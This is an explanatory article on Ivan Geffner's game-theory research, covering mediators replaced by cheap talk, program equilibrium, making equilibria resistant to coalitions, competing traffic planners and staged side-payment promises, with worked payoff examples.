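# Ivan Geffner's research on mediators, commitments and cooperation between self-interested agents

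## Geffner's work and the problem of cooperation between self-interested agents

Ivan Geffner is a game theorist and an assistant professor in Utrecht University's Mathematical Institute. He studies what must be added to a game so that players who care only about their own payoffs can reach, and keep to, an outcome that is good for all of them. Utrecht University's *Dr. Ivan Geffner Fuenmayor* lists his fields as game theory, algorithms and distributed computing. He took his doctorate in mathematics at Cornell with the thesis *Implementing Mediators with Cheap Talk* (2021). According to Underline's short biography, *Ivan Geffner*, his supervisor was the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, and Geffner then became a postdoc in the game theory group of the Technion in Haifa. The dblp publication list *Ivan Geffner* shows a series of papers with Moshe Tennenholtz of the Technion beginning in 2022.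 After the Technion, Geffner was at the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), which Vincent Conitzer directs at Carnegie Mellon University, before he joined Utrecht.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of failed cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or to defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

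| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **D** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

Each player starts at −1, and a player who cooperates gives up 1 so that the other gains 2. Defecting is therefore better by 1 whatever the other player does. A player who defects gets 1 instead of 0 against a cooperator, and −1 instead of −2 against a defector. So both defect and end with −1, although both would have had 0 if they had cooperated.

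Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Moving to mutual cooperation would be a strict Pareto improvement, since every player would gain. It would also raise social welfare, the sum of the payoffs, from −2 to 0.

The textbook solution is to repeat the game indefinitely. Suppose each player values a payoff in the next round at a fraction γ of the same payoff now. A player using the "grim trigger" strategy cooperates until someone defects, then defects forever. Defecting against this player brings 1 now and −1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 1 − γ/(1 − γ). If γ is at least ½, this is no better than the 0 from steady cooperation.

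Tit for tat, where a player cooperates first and then copies the other's last move, deters defection from the same value of γ upward, but its threat to retaliate is not credible. A player who retaliates against a defection starts an alternating series of payoffs, 1, −2, 1, −2 and so on, with a discounted total of (1 − 2γ)/(1 − γ²). For γ above ½ this total is negative, so the player would do better to forgive the defection and get 0. The stricter notion of subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring that the strategies remain a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points off path, which are reached only after a deviation. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that grim trigger meets this standard and tit for tat does not.

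Repetition doesn't help when a game is played only once, as in Conitzer and Oesterheld's example of nuclear war. The players then need some other addition to the game.

### Devices that change the game

In *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, Geffner (2026) calls such an addition a mediating device, "an institution that changes the strategic capabilities available to players". These devices differ a good deal in power, as the prisoner's dilemma illustrates.

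The mildest kind of mediator only collects reports from the players and sends back recommendations, which they are free to ignore. This doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player advised to cooperate still gains 1 by defecting. It matters in games where the players know different things or need to coordinate. In his early work, Geffner studied when players in such games could replace the mediator with cheap talk, meaning messages that don't bind them or directly affect their payoffs.

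A stronger mediator can act for the players who let it. Suppose it plays C for both players if both sign up, and D for a player who signs up alone. A player who stays out while the other signs up then faces D and gets at most −1. Both signing up is therefore an equilibrium, in which each player gets 0.

Other devices add new actions to the game, and Geffner and Tennenholtz have used these to deter deviations by groups. Others enforce payments. For example, if each player makes a binding promise to pay the other 1 for cooperating, neither player gains by defecting against a cooperator any more. The remaining devices reveal how the other player decides. These include program equilibrium, which is the natural comparison for Geffner's results because it achieves so much in a one-shot game.

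### Program equilibrium

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each player submit a program to a computer instead of choosing an action. Each program takes the text of the other program as input and outputs C or D. The players still choose once and simultaneously, so ordinary game theory applies, and a program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game.

Suppose both players submit the same program, which plays C if the other program's text is identical to its own and D otherwise. The texts match, so both programs play C and each player gets 0. If one player submits any other text, even that of a program that always cooperates, the comparison fails and the opponent's program plays D. The deviator then gets −1 by defecting or −2 by cooperating. Both are worse than 0, so neither player gains by deviating.

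The construction relies on a program being both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read, an observation Tennenholtz credits to John von Neumann. The programs compare their files, which always finishes, because two programs that each ran the other to find out its decision would run forever.

Tennenholtz then generalises to any finite game with any number of players. Define a player's threat point as the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player, given that the player responds as well as possible:

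vᵢ = min over the others' strategies of (max over i's own strategies of uᵢ)

In the prisoner's dilemma this is −1, since the worst the opponent can do is defect. The theorem states that a list of payoffs arises in some program equilibrium exactly when some combination of strategies, possibly randomised, produces it and no player gets less than their threat point. It is a "folk theorem", the name game theorists give to a family of similar results about repeated games. The proof extends the program above. Everyone submits the same text, which contains each player's part in the target outcome and, for each player, the strategy the others use to hold that player to the threat point if that player deviates.

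This covers many outcomes, some of them undesirable. If player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates with probability ¾, their expected payoffs are −0.5 and 0.25. Both are above −1, so some pair of programs makes this unequal outcome stable. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because no program gets more than −1 against one that always outputs D. Which equilibrium the players will reach is a separate problem, and it matters in practice. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite experiments in which standard learning algorithms applied to program games settled on mutual defection.

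### From copies to simulations

The copy test is also brittle. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, imagine someone from a different community who writes the same program slightly differently. The texts no longer match, so both programs defect, although the people who wrote them wanted the same thing.

One remedy is a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Two such programs cooperate with each other, but if the opponent is a large neural network, there may be no way to prove anything about its output. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) suggested simulating the opponent instead. His program cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against his own and copies the opponent's move. If two copies of his program meet, each simulation may start another,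 but every run has a chance ε of ending the chain. If ε is 1%, the chain averages a hundred runs. The last run cooperates, and all the earlier ones copy it.

The opponent cannot gain by deviating. If the opponent submits a program that cooperates with probability x, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)x, and with the payoffs above the opponent's expected payoff is −1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)x. For any ε below ½, this rises with x and reaches 0 only at x = 1. A program that always defects gets −0.98 when ε is 1%. The result depends only on how the opponent's program behaves, not on how it is written. Oesterheld likens the method to tit for tat, with the simulation replacing the previous round.

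With three players, each program would have to simulate two others, each of which simulates two more, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs one shared sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers, T, come before the first one below ε. If T is 0, the program acts at once. Otherwise, it simulates every program, including itself, on copies of the sequence with between one and T of the leading numbers removed. Each simulated program therefore finds a smaller count than the program that runs it, so the nesting stops after at most T levels. The original program then acts on the simulated history much as a player would in a later round of a repeated game.

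Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation with shared randomness can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than their threat point. They also prove that simulation-based programs cannot sustain all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem without shared randomness. Exactly which ones they can sustain is an open question.

Reading an opponent's code for its meaning, without running it, used to work badly in practice. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), the top finishers in a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament with open source code ignored their opponents' code. Language models are better at it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini,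 was right 88% of the time with comments and informative class names removed, and 84% with every name in the code scrambled. So the models were mostly following the logic rather than the labels, which the copy test cannot do. Still, one error in eight is a lot if each error can set off a punishment, and the strategies were programs written by people, not neural networks.

### Conditional commitments

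Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, consider conditional promises made through any device, not only a computer program, that picks a player's action in response to the other player's device. In one of their examples, each spouse in a divorce can hire a "flexible" lawyer, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. A device must respond to the other device, not to the other player's eventual action. Otherwise, one player could promise to match the other's action while the other promised to mismatch, and no outcome would fit both promises.

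Their two-player theorem also covers payoffs that Tennenholtz's does not, because their devices can in effect toss a coin together. In one of their games, each player either fights or gives way. If both fight, each gets 2; if only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other 0; if neither fights, both get 0. Tossing a joint coin to decide who fights gives each player 5 on average, while the best equal payoff they can get by randomising separately is 3.125.

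DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, extended the idea to players with private information. Their devices disclose a player's private information only to players whose devices belong to the agreed set, and punish the others without telling them anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved a folk theorem that includes every efficient outcome, but described the transparency it requires as beyond the systems of the time.

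### Why artificial agents might use such devices

Conitzer and Oesterheld's research agenda for FOCAL starts from the claim that designing individual agents well is not enough. In their example, two AI agents jointly provide a service that is only as good as its weaker half. Each agent cares about the overall quality, on a scale from 0 to 7, but gets a bonus of 4 for supplying the lower-quality half, split if they tie. Each therefore wants to supply slightly lower quality than the other, and the only equilibrium is quality 0. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave $500,000 to set up FOCAL, for 2021 to 2025.

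The hopeful part of the argument is that AI agents can be, as Conitzer puts it in Future of Life Institute's *Vincent Conitzer*, "fundamentally unlike strategic human agents". People cannot give others a readable copy of their decision-making, but an AI agent that manages a charitable fund, for example, might well run on open-source code, if only because donors insist on it. Software is also routinely copied, so an AI agent may face an exact copy of itself, which few people ever do.

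Simulation also changes incentives. Conitzer and Oesterheld consider a game in which one player can send another $10, the money triples on the way, and the recipient can send some back. A selfish human recipient keeps all $30. An AI recipient might be inside a simulation that the sender is running to decide whether to send the money, which gives it a reason to return some. Conitzer and Oesterheld also suggest a form of disarmament in which two agents take turns committing to lines of code that rule out some of their own options.

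All of this assumes that the code the agents show each other is the code that will act. Tennenholtz's model guarantees this because one computer receives the programs and runs them. Agents from rival companies would need some other way to establish that the code they show is the code they run.

Geffner and his colleagues discuss program equilibrium as related work, but he did not invent it and has not published theorems about it. They remark that in program equilibrium, as in their own model, players commit to something before play and so reach outcomes they could not otherwise reach. In 2026 Geffner listed it among devices that others have studied. His own theorems concern mediators and their replacement by talk, added actions, and enforceable payments. They apply to players in general, human or artificial, and none requires one player to read another's code.

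## Replacing a trusted mediator and deterring coalitions

Every player must trust the mediator, even one that only makes recommendations, and there may be no one they all trust. In his early work on cheap talk, most of it with Halpern, Geffner studied when the players can do without a mediator.

### What it means to replace a mediator

Suppose a group of computers must agree on 0 or 1, although some of them may be faulty or hostile. A mediator can easily solve this by collecting each computer's value and sending the majority value back to all of them. Without a mediator, a hostile computer can tell some of the others 0 and the rest 1, and the honest ones may disagree as a result.

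Geffner and Halpern worked on the general problem with Ittai Abraham and Danny Dolev in *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (2018). The paper covers any game in which players have private information and each make one move at the same time. Before moving, they can talk either to a mediator or only to each other (cheap talk). Cheap talk replaces the mediator if it is still an equilibrium and leads to the same moves with the same probabilities, whatever the players' private information.

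The equilibrium has to meet a stricter standard than Nash equilibrium. It is *k-resilient* if no coalition of up to k players can deviate together in a way that benefits all its members, even if they pool what they know. With k = 1, this is ordinary Nash equilibrium. It is *t-immune* if no group of up to t players can lower anyone else's payoff, whatever they do. Immunity covers players with unknown motives, who may be malicious or just odd. Abraham and colleagues give the example of Gnutella, a file-sharing network where sharing had drawbacks for the user and no obvious benefit. Almost 70% of users shared nothing, as one would expect, but the top 1% of hosts supplied nearly half of all responses.

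### How secret sharing does the mediator's work

The players can do the mediator's calculation themselves with secure multiparty computation, a set of methods that cryptographers developed in the 1980s. These methods build on Adi Shamir's secret sharing. The owner of a secret number picks a random polynomial of degree d whose value at 0 is the secret, and gives player i the value at i, called a share. Any d + 1 shares determine the polynomial, while d shares reveal nothing about the secret.

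For example, suppose three players count modulo 11, so 11 becomes 0, 12 becomes 1 and so on. Player 1 has the secret 5, picks the line 5 + 2x and deals the shares 7, 9 and 0. Player 2 has the secret 3, picks 3 + 4x and deals 7, 0 and 4. Each player adds the two shares they hold, which gives 3, 9 and 4. These lie on the line 8 + 6x, whose value at 0 is 8, the sum of the secrets. Player 3 learns this sum but neither secret.

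The players can also multiply shares, but this doubles the degree, so they need another exchange of messages to bring it back down. With addition and multiplication, they can compute any rule a mediator could apply to a finite set of reports. If the rule involves chance, each player contributes a secret random number and they use the sum. At the end, everyone sends player i their shares of player i's recommendation, so only player i can read it.

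Counting shares gives a rough idea of how many players this takes. Suppose k players may collude for gain and t may be malicious. The polynomial's degree must be at least k + t, or these players could read the secrets. They can also send false shares, and correcting e false shares of a polynomial of degree d takes d + 2e + 1 shares in all. With d and e equal to k + t, the players need 3(k + t) + 1 shares. This matches the actual threshold of n > 3k + 3t in a synchronous system, where messages arrive in regular rounds.

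Fewer players are enough if the game has a *punishment strategy*, a way of playing that leaves deviators worse off than in equilibrium, whatever they do, as long as all the others use it. The players then only have to detect false shares, not correct them. With k colluders and no malicious players, 2k + 1 shares are enough, because the k + 1 honest shares determine the polynomial, and false shares don't fit it. The threshold therefore falls to n > 2k, or to n > 2k + 3t with t malicious players, whom a punishment may not deter.

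Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2018), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, proved that these synchronous thresholds are the best possible. Below them, cheap talk can replace some mediators but not others. They also found that in the smallest case, three players with a punishment strategy, no protocol with a fixed maximum number of rounds works for all such games, because the threat of punishment stops working near the end. The number of rounds has to be random, though it is small on average.

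### When messages can be late

On a real network, a message may take any amount of time. A player who has heard nothing from another can't tell whether that player is malicious or just slow. The players must therefore be able to carry on without hearing from k + t of the others, even though k + t of those they do hear from may be lying. This raises the number of players needed to roughly 4(k + t) + 1.

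Abraham and colleagues assume that a scheduler chooses the message delays, subject only to the rule that every message eventually arrives. They assign no probabilities to the delays and require an equilibrium under every possible scheduler. Colluders can in effect work with the scheduler, since a player can signal to it by sending itself empty messages. In the model of *Security in Asynchronous Interactive Systems* (2019), the scheduler treats the mediator like any other agent, so the mediator's messages can be late too. Cheap talk must therefore reproduce the whole range of outcomes that different delays could have produced with the mediator.

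| | Synchronous | Asynchronous | Asynchronous, small error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment strategy | n > 3k + 3t | n > 4k + 4t | n > 3k + 3t |
| Punishment strategy, payoffs known | n > 2k + 3t | n > 3k + 4t | n > 2k + 3t |

Without malicious players, a punishment strategy lowers the requirement to n > 2k in synchronous systems and n > 3k in asynchronous ones. The asynchronous figures in the bottom row depend on what players do in the game if they are left waiting forever, which can happen when colluders fall silent. Abraham and colleagues let each player leave a kind of will, an instruction for what to play if the communication never ends. The will can contain the punishment, so that colluders don't gain by falling silent. If the rules impose a default move instead, a punishment strategy seems to help only when that move is itself a punishment.

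Even with wills, an arbitrary punishment may fail. In one of their examples, all players get 1 if they all play 0, and 2 if they all play 1. A mediator picks one of the two numbers at random and tells everyone to play it, so each player gets 1.5 on average. The punishment is a third action that gives everyone 1.1. Before announcing the number, the mediator sends each player a scrambled hint, and two colluders can work out the number by comparing hints. If it is 0, they expect only 1, so they stop communicating to trigger the punishment and get 1.1 instead. Abraham and colleagues avoid this by first rewriting the mediator's strategy so that it reveals essentially nothing except the action to play.

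Geffner and Halpern (2021), in *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems*, showed that the asynchronous threshold without punishment also cannot be lowered. Whenever k + t + 1 < n ≤ 4(k + t), some equilibrium with a mediator has no cheap-talk replacement.

The proof centers on a case with four players, one of them malicious. Each holds 0 or 1, and they must compute the majority, with a tie counting as 1. Suppose all four hold 0, player 3 is malicious, and the scheduler delays player 4. Players 1 and 2 must finish without hearing from player 4, since it might be malicious and never speak. The protocol must keep inputs secret, so the messages between players 1 and 2 can be the same whether player 1 holds 0 and player 2 holds 1 or the reverse. Player 3 can therefore talk to each of them as if the other held 1, and claim to hold 1 too. Each sees two 1s against its own 0 and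 outputs 1. A mediator would have returned 0, because player 3 could have lied only about its own number.

Geffner and Halpern left open whether n > 3k + 4t, the threshold with punishment, is the best possible too.

Cheap talk also needs a trusted private channel between each pair of players. Cryptography can lower the required number of players as far as n > k + t if the players accept a small error, but it needs a trusted system for certifying their keys. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern concede that this moves the trust elsewhere. They argue that groups on the internet form and change too quickly to hire a mediator each time, and may find the channels and keys easier to trust.

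All of these theorems require the equilibrium with the mediator to be k-resilient already, and many equilibria are not. Cheap talk preserves k-resilience but cannot create it.

### Giving colluders a reason to betray each other

In *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023), Geffner and Tennenholtz asked whether a designer could make an equilibrium resistant to coalitions by giving the players extra actions. They published the work at a conference in 2024 as *Making a Nash Equilibrium Resilient to Coalitions*.

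Their example has three pirates and a treasure of 300 coins. Each pirate cooperates or defects. If exactly two defect, they overpower the third and take 150 coins each. In every other case, all three get 100. Cooperation by all three is a Nash equilibrium, since a lone defector still gets 100, but any two pirates can gain 50 each by defecting together.

Now add a third action, Betray. It changes nothing unless exactly two pirates fail to cooperate. In that case those two get the following payoffs, with the row player's first:

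| | Defect | Betray |
|---|---|---|
| **Defect** | 150, 150 | 0, 300 |
| **Betray** | 300, 0 | 0, 0 |

Two pirates who agree to defect can still get 150 each. But each would then do better by betraying the other and taking all 300. If both do this, they kill each other and the cooperating pirate gets everything.

Cooperation has become a *semi-strong* equilibrium, a notion that Tennenholtz had introduced earlier with Michal Penn and Maria Polukarov. In a semi-strong equilibrium, every joint deviation has a weak member. This is someone who either doesn't gain from the plan or could gain even more by abandoning it while the other members stick to it. In symbols, for every coalition S that switches from the equilibrium σ to a joint plan τ, some member i has

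uᵢ(σ) ≥ uᵢ(τ) or uᵢ(τ with i's part replaced) > uᵢ(τ),

where the players outside S keep to σ throughout. The older notion of *strong* equilibrium insists on the first condition, so it rules out every joint deviation that benefits all its members, including unstable ones. The pirates' equilibrium fails that test, because 150 is more than 100.

Geffner and Tennenholtz prove that a designer can do this for any Nash equilibrium of any game with bounded payoffs. The designer adds actions and chooses their payoffs, while the original actions keep their original payoffs. There are two theorems:

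- If the players' private information is independent, or they have none, the designer can make the chosen equilibrium semi-strong and at least as good for every player as any other Nash equilibrium of the new game. Player i ends up with at most |Aᵢ| · n · |A|max actions, where |Aᵢ| is the number i started with, n is the number of players and |A|max is the largest number that any player started with.
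- If private information is correlated, the equilibrium again becomes semi-strong, but the comparison with other equilibria is slightly weaker. Any group of two or more players gets at least as much in total as in any other Nash equilibrium, so at most one player can prefer a different one. Player i ends up with |Aᵢ| + |A| actions, where |A| counts all the combinations of actions that the players could choose.

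With ten players and two actions each, the first bound is 40 actions per player and the second is 1,026.

### Reports and bets

If the chosen equilibrium is pure, meaning nobody randomises, one extra action called "report" is enough. A lone reporter gets more than the original game's highest payoff if someone else has deviated, and less than its lowest payoff if no one has. Deviators also get less than the lowest payoff, and players who kept to the equilibrium get their equilibrium payoff. If several players report, they all count as deviators. A coalition whose members all gain therefore cannot contain a reporter, and any of its members would do better by reporting.

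A mixed equilibrium is harder to protect because a deviation may look like the result of chance. Suppose each player picks 0 or 1 and gets a payoff of 1 if at least half of the players made the same choice, and 0 otherwise. It is an equilibrium for every player to toss a coin, but two players can gain by agreeing to pick 0, and the others cannot tell whether a player who picked 0 tossed a coin.

Geffner and Tennenholtz therefore let each player attach a bet to their ordinary action, such as "player 2 will play 0". If player 2 should play 0 with probability p, a correct bet wins 1 − p and a wrong one loses p. When player 2 actually plays 0 with probability q, the bet is worth

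q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p

on average. That is nothing if player 2 keeps to the equilibrium, and something positive if player 2 plays 0 too often. In the coin game, a colluder who knows that a partner will always pick 0 can earn ½ by betting on it.

A winning bet also lowers its target's payoff by an amount C. Suppose a coalition has deviated and none of its members wants to change anything. They must be betting on each other, since there are profitable bets to make, so some member's action must attract at least 1/|A|max bets on average. The designer sets C above M · |A|max, where M is the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs in the original game. The bets on that action then lower the member's payoff by more than M on average, while switching actions could lower it by at most M in the original game. The member would therefore rather play something else, so the coalition's deviation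 is not stable.

Bets of this kind can miss a deviation that relies on correlated information. In another example, three players each receive a private bit, and the three bits always add up to an odd number. Everyone gets 1 if the bits the players choose also have an odd sum, and 0 otherwise. Choosing by coin toss is an equilibrium in which each player gets ½ on average. If all three play their private bits instead, each gets 1, yet every player still plays 0 half the time, and no player can predict what any other will play. But a player whose bit is 0 knows that the other two will play either 0 and 1 or 1 and 0. Each of those combinations now has probability ½ instead of ¼, so a bet on one of them earns ¼ on average. Bets on whole combinations therefore detect the deviation, and they are why the second theorem has many more actions.

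The method protects whichever equilibrium the designer picks, even a bad one. In this example, it deters a deviation that would have doubled everyone's payoff. Adding actions also cannot make mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, because each player can still defect to gain an extra 1.

### What the designer and the colluders must be able to do

The designer must be able to impose the new payoffs, which can be very large. In the construction for correlated information, C is 2|A|(M + 1). With ten players, two actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, one winning bet lowers every other player's payoff by 4,096. Geffner and Tennenholtz note that rational players with full information should never use the extra actions, so the designer could bluff about them. The bluff works only if potential colluders believe it. Geffner and Tennenholtz leave open how much a designer must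 really be able to promise.

Malicious players can also use the bets to harm honest ones. Betting on an honest player doesn't lower the bettor's expected payoff, but it lowers the target's payoff whenever the bet wins. In the coin game, C is more than 2 and the bet wins half the time, so one malicious player can make an honest player lose more than the game could ever pay. The strengthened equilibrium is therefore not t-immune, even for t = 1.

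A more basic limit is that the deterrent works only if colluders are free to betray each other. The Betray action puts two pirates who plan to rob the third in something very close to a prisoner's dilemma, and anything that solves the prisoner's dilemma for honest players also solves it for them. If each makes a binding promise to forfeit 151 coins for betraying the other, betrayal brings only 149 and both keep to the plan. Programs that read each other's code could also keep them to it.

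Adding actions can't fix this, because the original actions keep their payoffs. Two pirates who can bind themselves to defect will always get 150 each against an honest third. Only a strong equilibrium would stop them, and adding actions can't make an equilibrium strong if it wasn't strong in the original game. The original game may not have a strong equilibrium either, since Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) note in *Computing Equilibrium Beyond Unilateral Deviation* that strong equilibria generally fail to exist.

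If colluders can bind themselves, only k-resilience still protects against them, since it doesn't depend on betrayal, but it holds only for coalitions of up to k players. Geffner and Tennenholtz suggest combining the two methods. The players use a cheap-talk protocol built for k = 1, which with a punishment strategy needs three players in a synchronous system and four in an asynchronous one. The designer adds actions to deter larger coalitions, which works only if the members of those coalitions can betray each other.

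### Competing traffic planners

In the later paper *When Competition Helps* (Geffner, Karpas and Tennenholtz, 2025), groups of players do act as one. The players are autonomous cars, and each company routes a fleet of them. Each company controls a fixed share of the traffic and wants to minimise the total travel time of its own cars. It recommends a route to each car every day, and the cars can refuse.

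Two roads lead from A to B. The top road always takes time 1, and the bottom road takes a time equal to the fraction of traffic that uses it. The average travel time is lowest, at ¾, when traffic splits evenly. But then the bottom road takes only ½, so drivers on the top road want to switch. If they all do, everyone's trip takes time 1.

Geffner and colleagues look for strategies with four properties:

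- No group of a planner's cars gains in the long run by refusing its routes.
- No planner gains in the long run by changing its strategy.
- Traffic always returns to the best split, whatever has happened before.
- No planner ever chooses routes that hurt every planner at once, itself included.

Their strategy starts with the even split and rotates the cars between the roads, so that each car averages ¾. If some cars don't take the top road when assigned to it, the planners switch for a while to selfish routing, where each planner does the best it can for its own cars given the others' routing. Let F be the share of traffic on the bottom road under selfish routing. A car that stays on the bottom road then takes time F, so the threat deters this if F is more than ¾. Geffner and colleagues prove that strategies with all four properties exist if F is above ¾, and that none exist if it is below.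 When F is exactly ¾, they exist only if no planner's selfish routing puts all its cars on the bottom road.

With n planners of equal size, F is n/(n + 1). A single planner would choose the even split even when acting selfishly, so it cannot credibly threaten to make the bottom road worse. F is only ⅔ with two planners and ⅘ with four, in which case each day of defection leads to 12 days of selfish routing. More generally, the four properties are achievable if every planner has less than a quarter of the traffic, and unachievable if there are at most two planners or if one has more than half the traffic.

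For two or more planners, these impossibility results depend on the fourth property. Without it, planners could respond to a deviation by sending all their traffic down the bottom road for several days, and punish any planner that didn't join in. Geffner and colleagues exclude this as implausible, because each planner would be hurting its own cars only to avoid being punished. Their proofs cover just the two-road network, but they conjecture that similar thresholds, with different numbers, hold for any network where selfish routing slows traffic overall.

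## Promising side payments in small steps

Binding promises of payment can produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, which adding actions can't do. In *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, Geffner and colleagues study players who can promise each other side payments before they play, which are transfers owed only if a specified outcome occurs.

In the earlier example, each player in the prisoner's dilemma promises to pay the other 1 for cooperating. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out. If only one does, the defector pays 1. The payoffs become:

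| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **D** | 0, −1 | −1, −1 |

Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, but a player would do equally well by defecting. If each player promises 1.1 instead, cooperating earns 0.1 more than defecting, whatever the other player does.

So suitable promises exist. Whether self-interested players would choose to make them is less clear.

### How promises can backfire

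The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who can bargain without cost will use contracts to reach an efficient outcome, one that leaves no room for a Pareto improvement. Jackson and Wilkie's *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000, final version 2005) examined this argument in a model where all players simultaneously make public, enforceable promises of any size before they play. Even though everyone knows all the payoffs and contracts cost nothing, the outcome can be inefficient. In some games that have an efficient equilibrium without promises, allowing promises leaves only inefficient equilibria.

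Geffner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

Social welfare is highest, at 3, when player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight. If player 1 promises to pay 20 to player 2 for that outcome, player 1's payoff from it falls from 1 to −19. Player 1 will then go straight whatever player 2 does, so player 2's best response is to swerve. Player 1 never has to pay and gets 2 instead of 1, but welfare falls from 3 to 2.

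Jackson and Wilkie give the example of a public good to which two players can contribute. If both contribute, each gets 2, and if neither does, each gets 0. A lone contributor gets −1 and the other player gets 4. If each promises the other 2 for contributing, both contributing is an equilibrium. But player 1 can do better by promising 1.1 if player 2 contributes alone and 10 if both contribute. Having to pay 10 deters player 1 from contributing, and the 1.1 is just enough to make player 2 contribute alone. Player 1 then gets 2.9 instead of 2, and welfare falls from 4 to 3. This doesn't work in the prisoner's dilemma above, where player 1 would have to pay more than 1 to get the other player to cooperate alone and would gain only 1 in return.

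Jackson and Wilkie suggest that where promises fail in this way, we should expect institutions to emerge that restrict which contracts people can make. *Alternate contracts for side payments* reports more efficiency "of a certain type" when two players take turns making offers than when they make them at the same time. Geffner and colleagues restrict the size of the promises instead.

### The staged protocol

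Their protocol works as follows, with a fixed cap δ on promises:

1. Each player promises payments for any outcomes they like, to other players or to nobody. Paying nobody is money burning. A player can add at most δ per outcome in each round.
2. Everyone sees the promises, and the payoffs change accordingly.
3. The players vote on whether to continue. If all agree, they return to step 1 and add further promises. A single vote against ends the phase.
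4. They play the game with all the promises made so far in force.

The following game shows why this helps:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **B** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

Player 2 always does better with A, so both play A and get 0. They could share 7 at (B, B) if player 1 compensated player 2. But player 1 only has to promise 1 to make (B, B) an equilibrium, since player 2 would then get −2 whether it stayed with B or switched to A. If player 1 could count on (B, B) after that, it would have no reason to offer more, and player 2 would get −2 instead of the 0 it gets without payments.

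With a cap of 1, the players can instead plan on six rounds. In each, player 1 promises player 2 another 1 if they play (B, B):

| Promises made | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1's payoff at (B, B)** | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| **Player 2's payoff at (B, B)** | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

They then vote to stop and play (B, B), for payoffs of 4 and 3. If anyone departs from the plan, both immediately vote to stop and play A. This threat is credible because a player who switches from A to B while the opponent plays A loses 2, and nobody can change a payoff by more than 1 in a single round, so (A, A) remains an equilibrium after any one deviation. Stopping the payments early would leave Player 1 with 0 instead of 4.

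The players could reach the same payoffs with one promise of 6 if each player could afterwards cancel all the promises and return to the original game. Geffner and colleagues use this "rollback" option as a benchmark, but consider it unrealistic because it lets players void each other's binding contracts. The staged protocol achieves nearly as much without rollback.

### Gradual disarmament

Geffner and colleagues compare their protocol to disarmament talks, where each side gives up weapons gradually so that it is never too exposed. *Disarmament Games* (Deng and Conitzer, 2017) models such talks as a game in which two players take turns giving up some of their own actions.

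One example adds a third action, Painful, to a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The row player gives up Defect first. If the talks ended there, the column player would defect, the row player would answer with Painful, and each would get 0.5. The column player therefore gives up Defect too, and both cooperate.

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma this doesn't work, because once one player has given up Defect, the other prefers to keep it. Deng and Conitzer then let players gradually lower the highest probability with which they can defect. Whoever is due to take the last step would still gain by refusing, so a biased coin toss after each step determines whether the talks end, and nobody knows which step is the last. With their payoffs, this works if the chance of ending is at most ⅔ and the steps are small enough. They prove that for any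 feasible payoffs above what each player could guarantee alone, disarmament of this kind can give both players at least that much. In a follow-up, *Disarmament Games with Resource* (2018), they proved a similar result for players who give up fractions of a resource instead of actions.

The six promises still work when the players know which round is last, because (A, A) is still an equilibrium when the sixth promise is due. The players can switch to it to punish a refusal. In the disarmament version of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting as much as possible is always the only equilibrium, so the players have no worse equilibrium to switch to as punishment.

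### When one small promise destroys the threat

Staged promises don't work for every game, however small the cap. Geffner and colleagues give this counterexample:

| | A | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | 0, 5 |
| **C** | 0, 0 | 6, 6 | 1, 7 |
| **B** | 5, 0 | 7, 1 | 9, 2 |

Welfare is highest at (C, C), which is not an equilibrium because either player would switch to B to get 7. (A, A) is a fragile equilibrium, since either player could switch to B and still get 5. In the first round, player 1 promises to burn δ at (A, A) and to pay player 2 δ at (A, B), and then votes to stop. B is now strictly better for player 1 than A or C, whatever player 2 does. Player 2's best response is also B, so player 1 gets 9 and player 2 gets 2.

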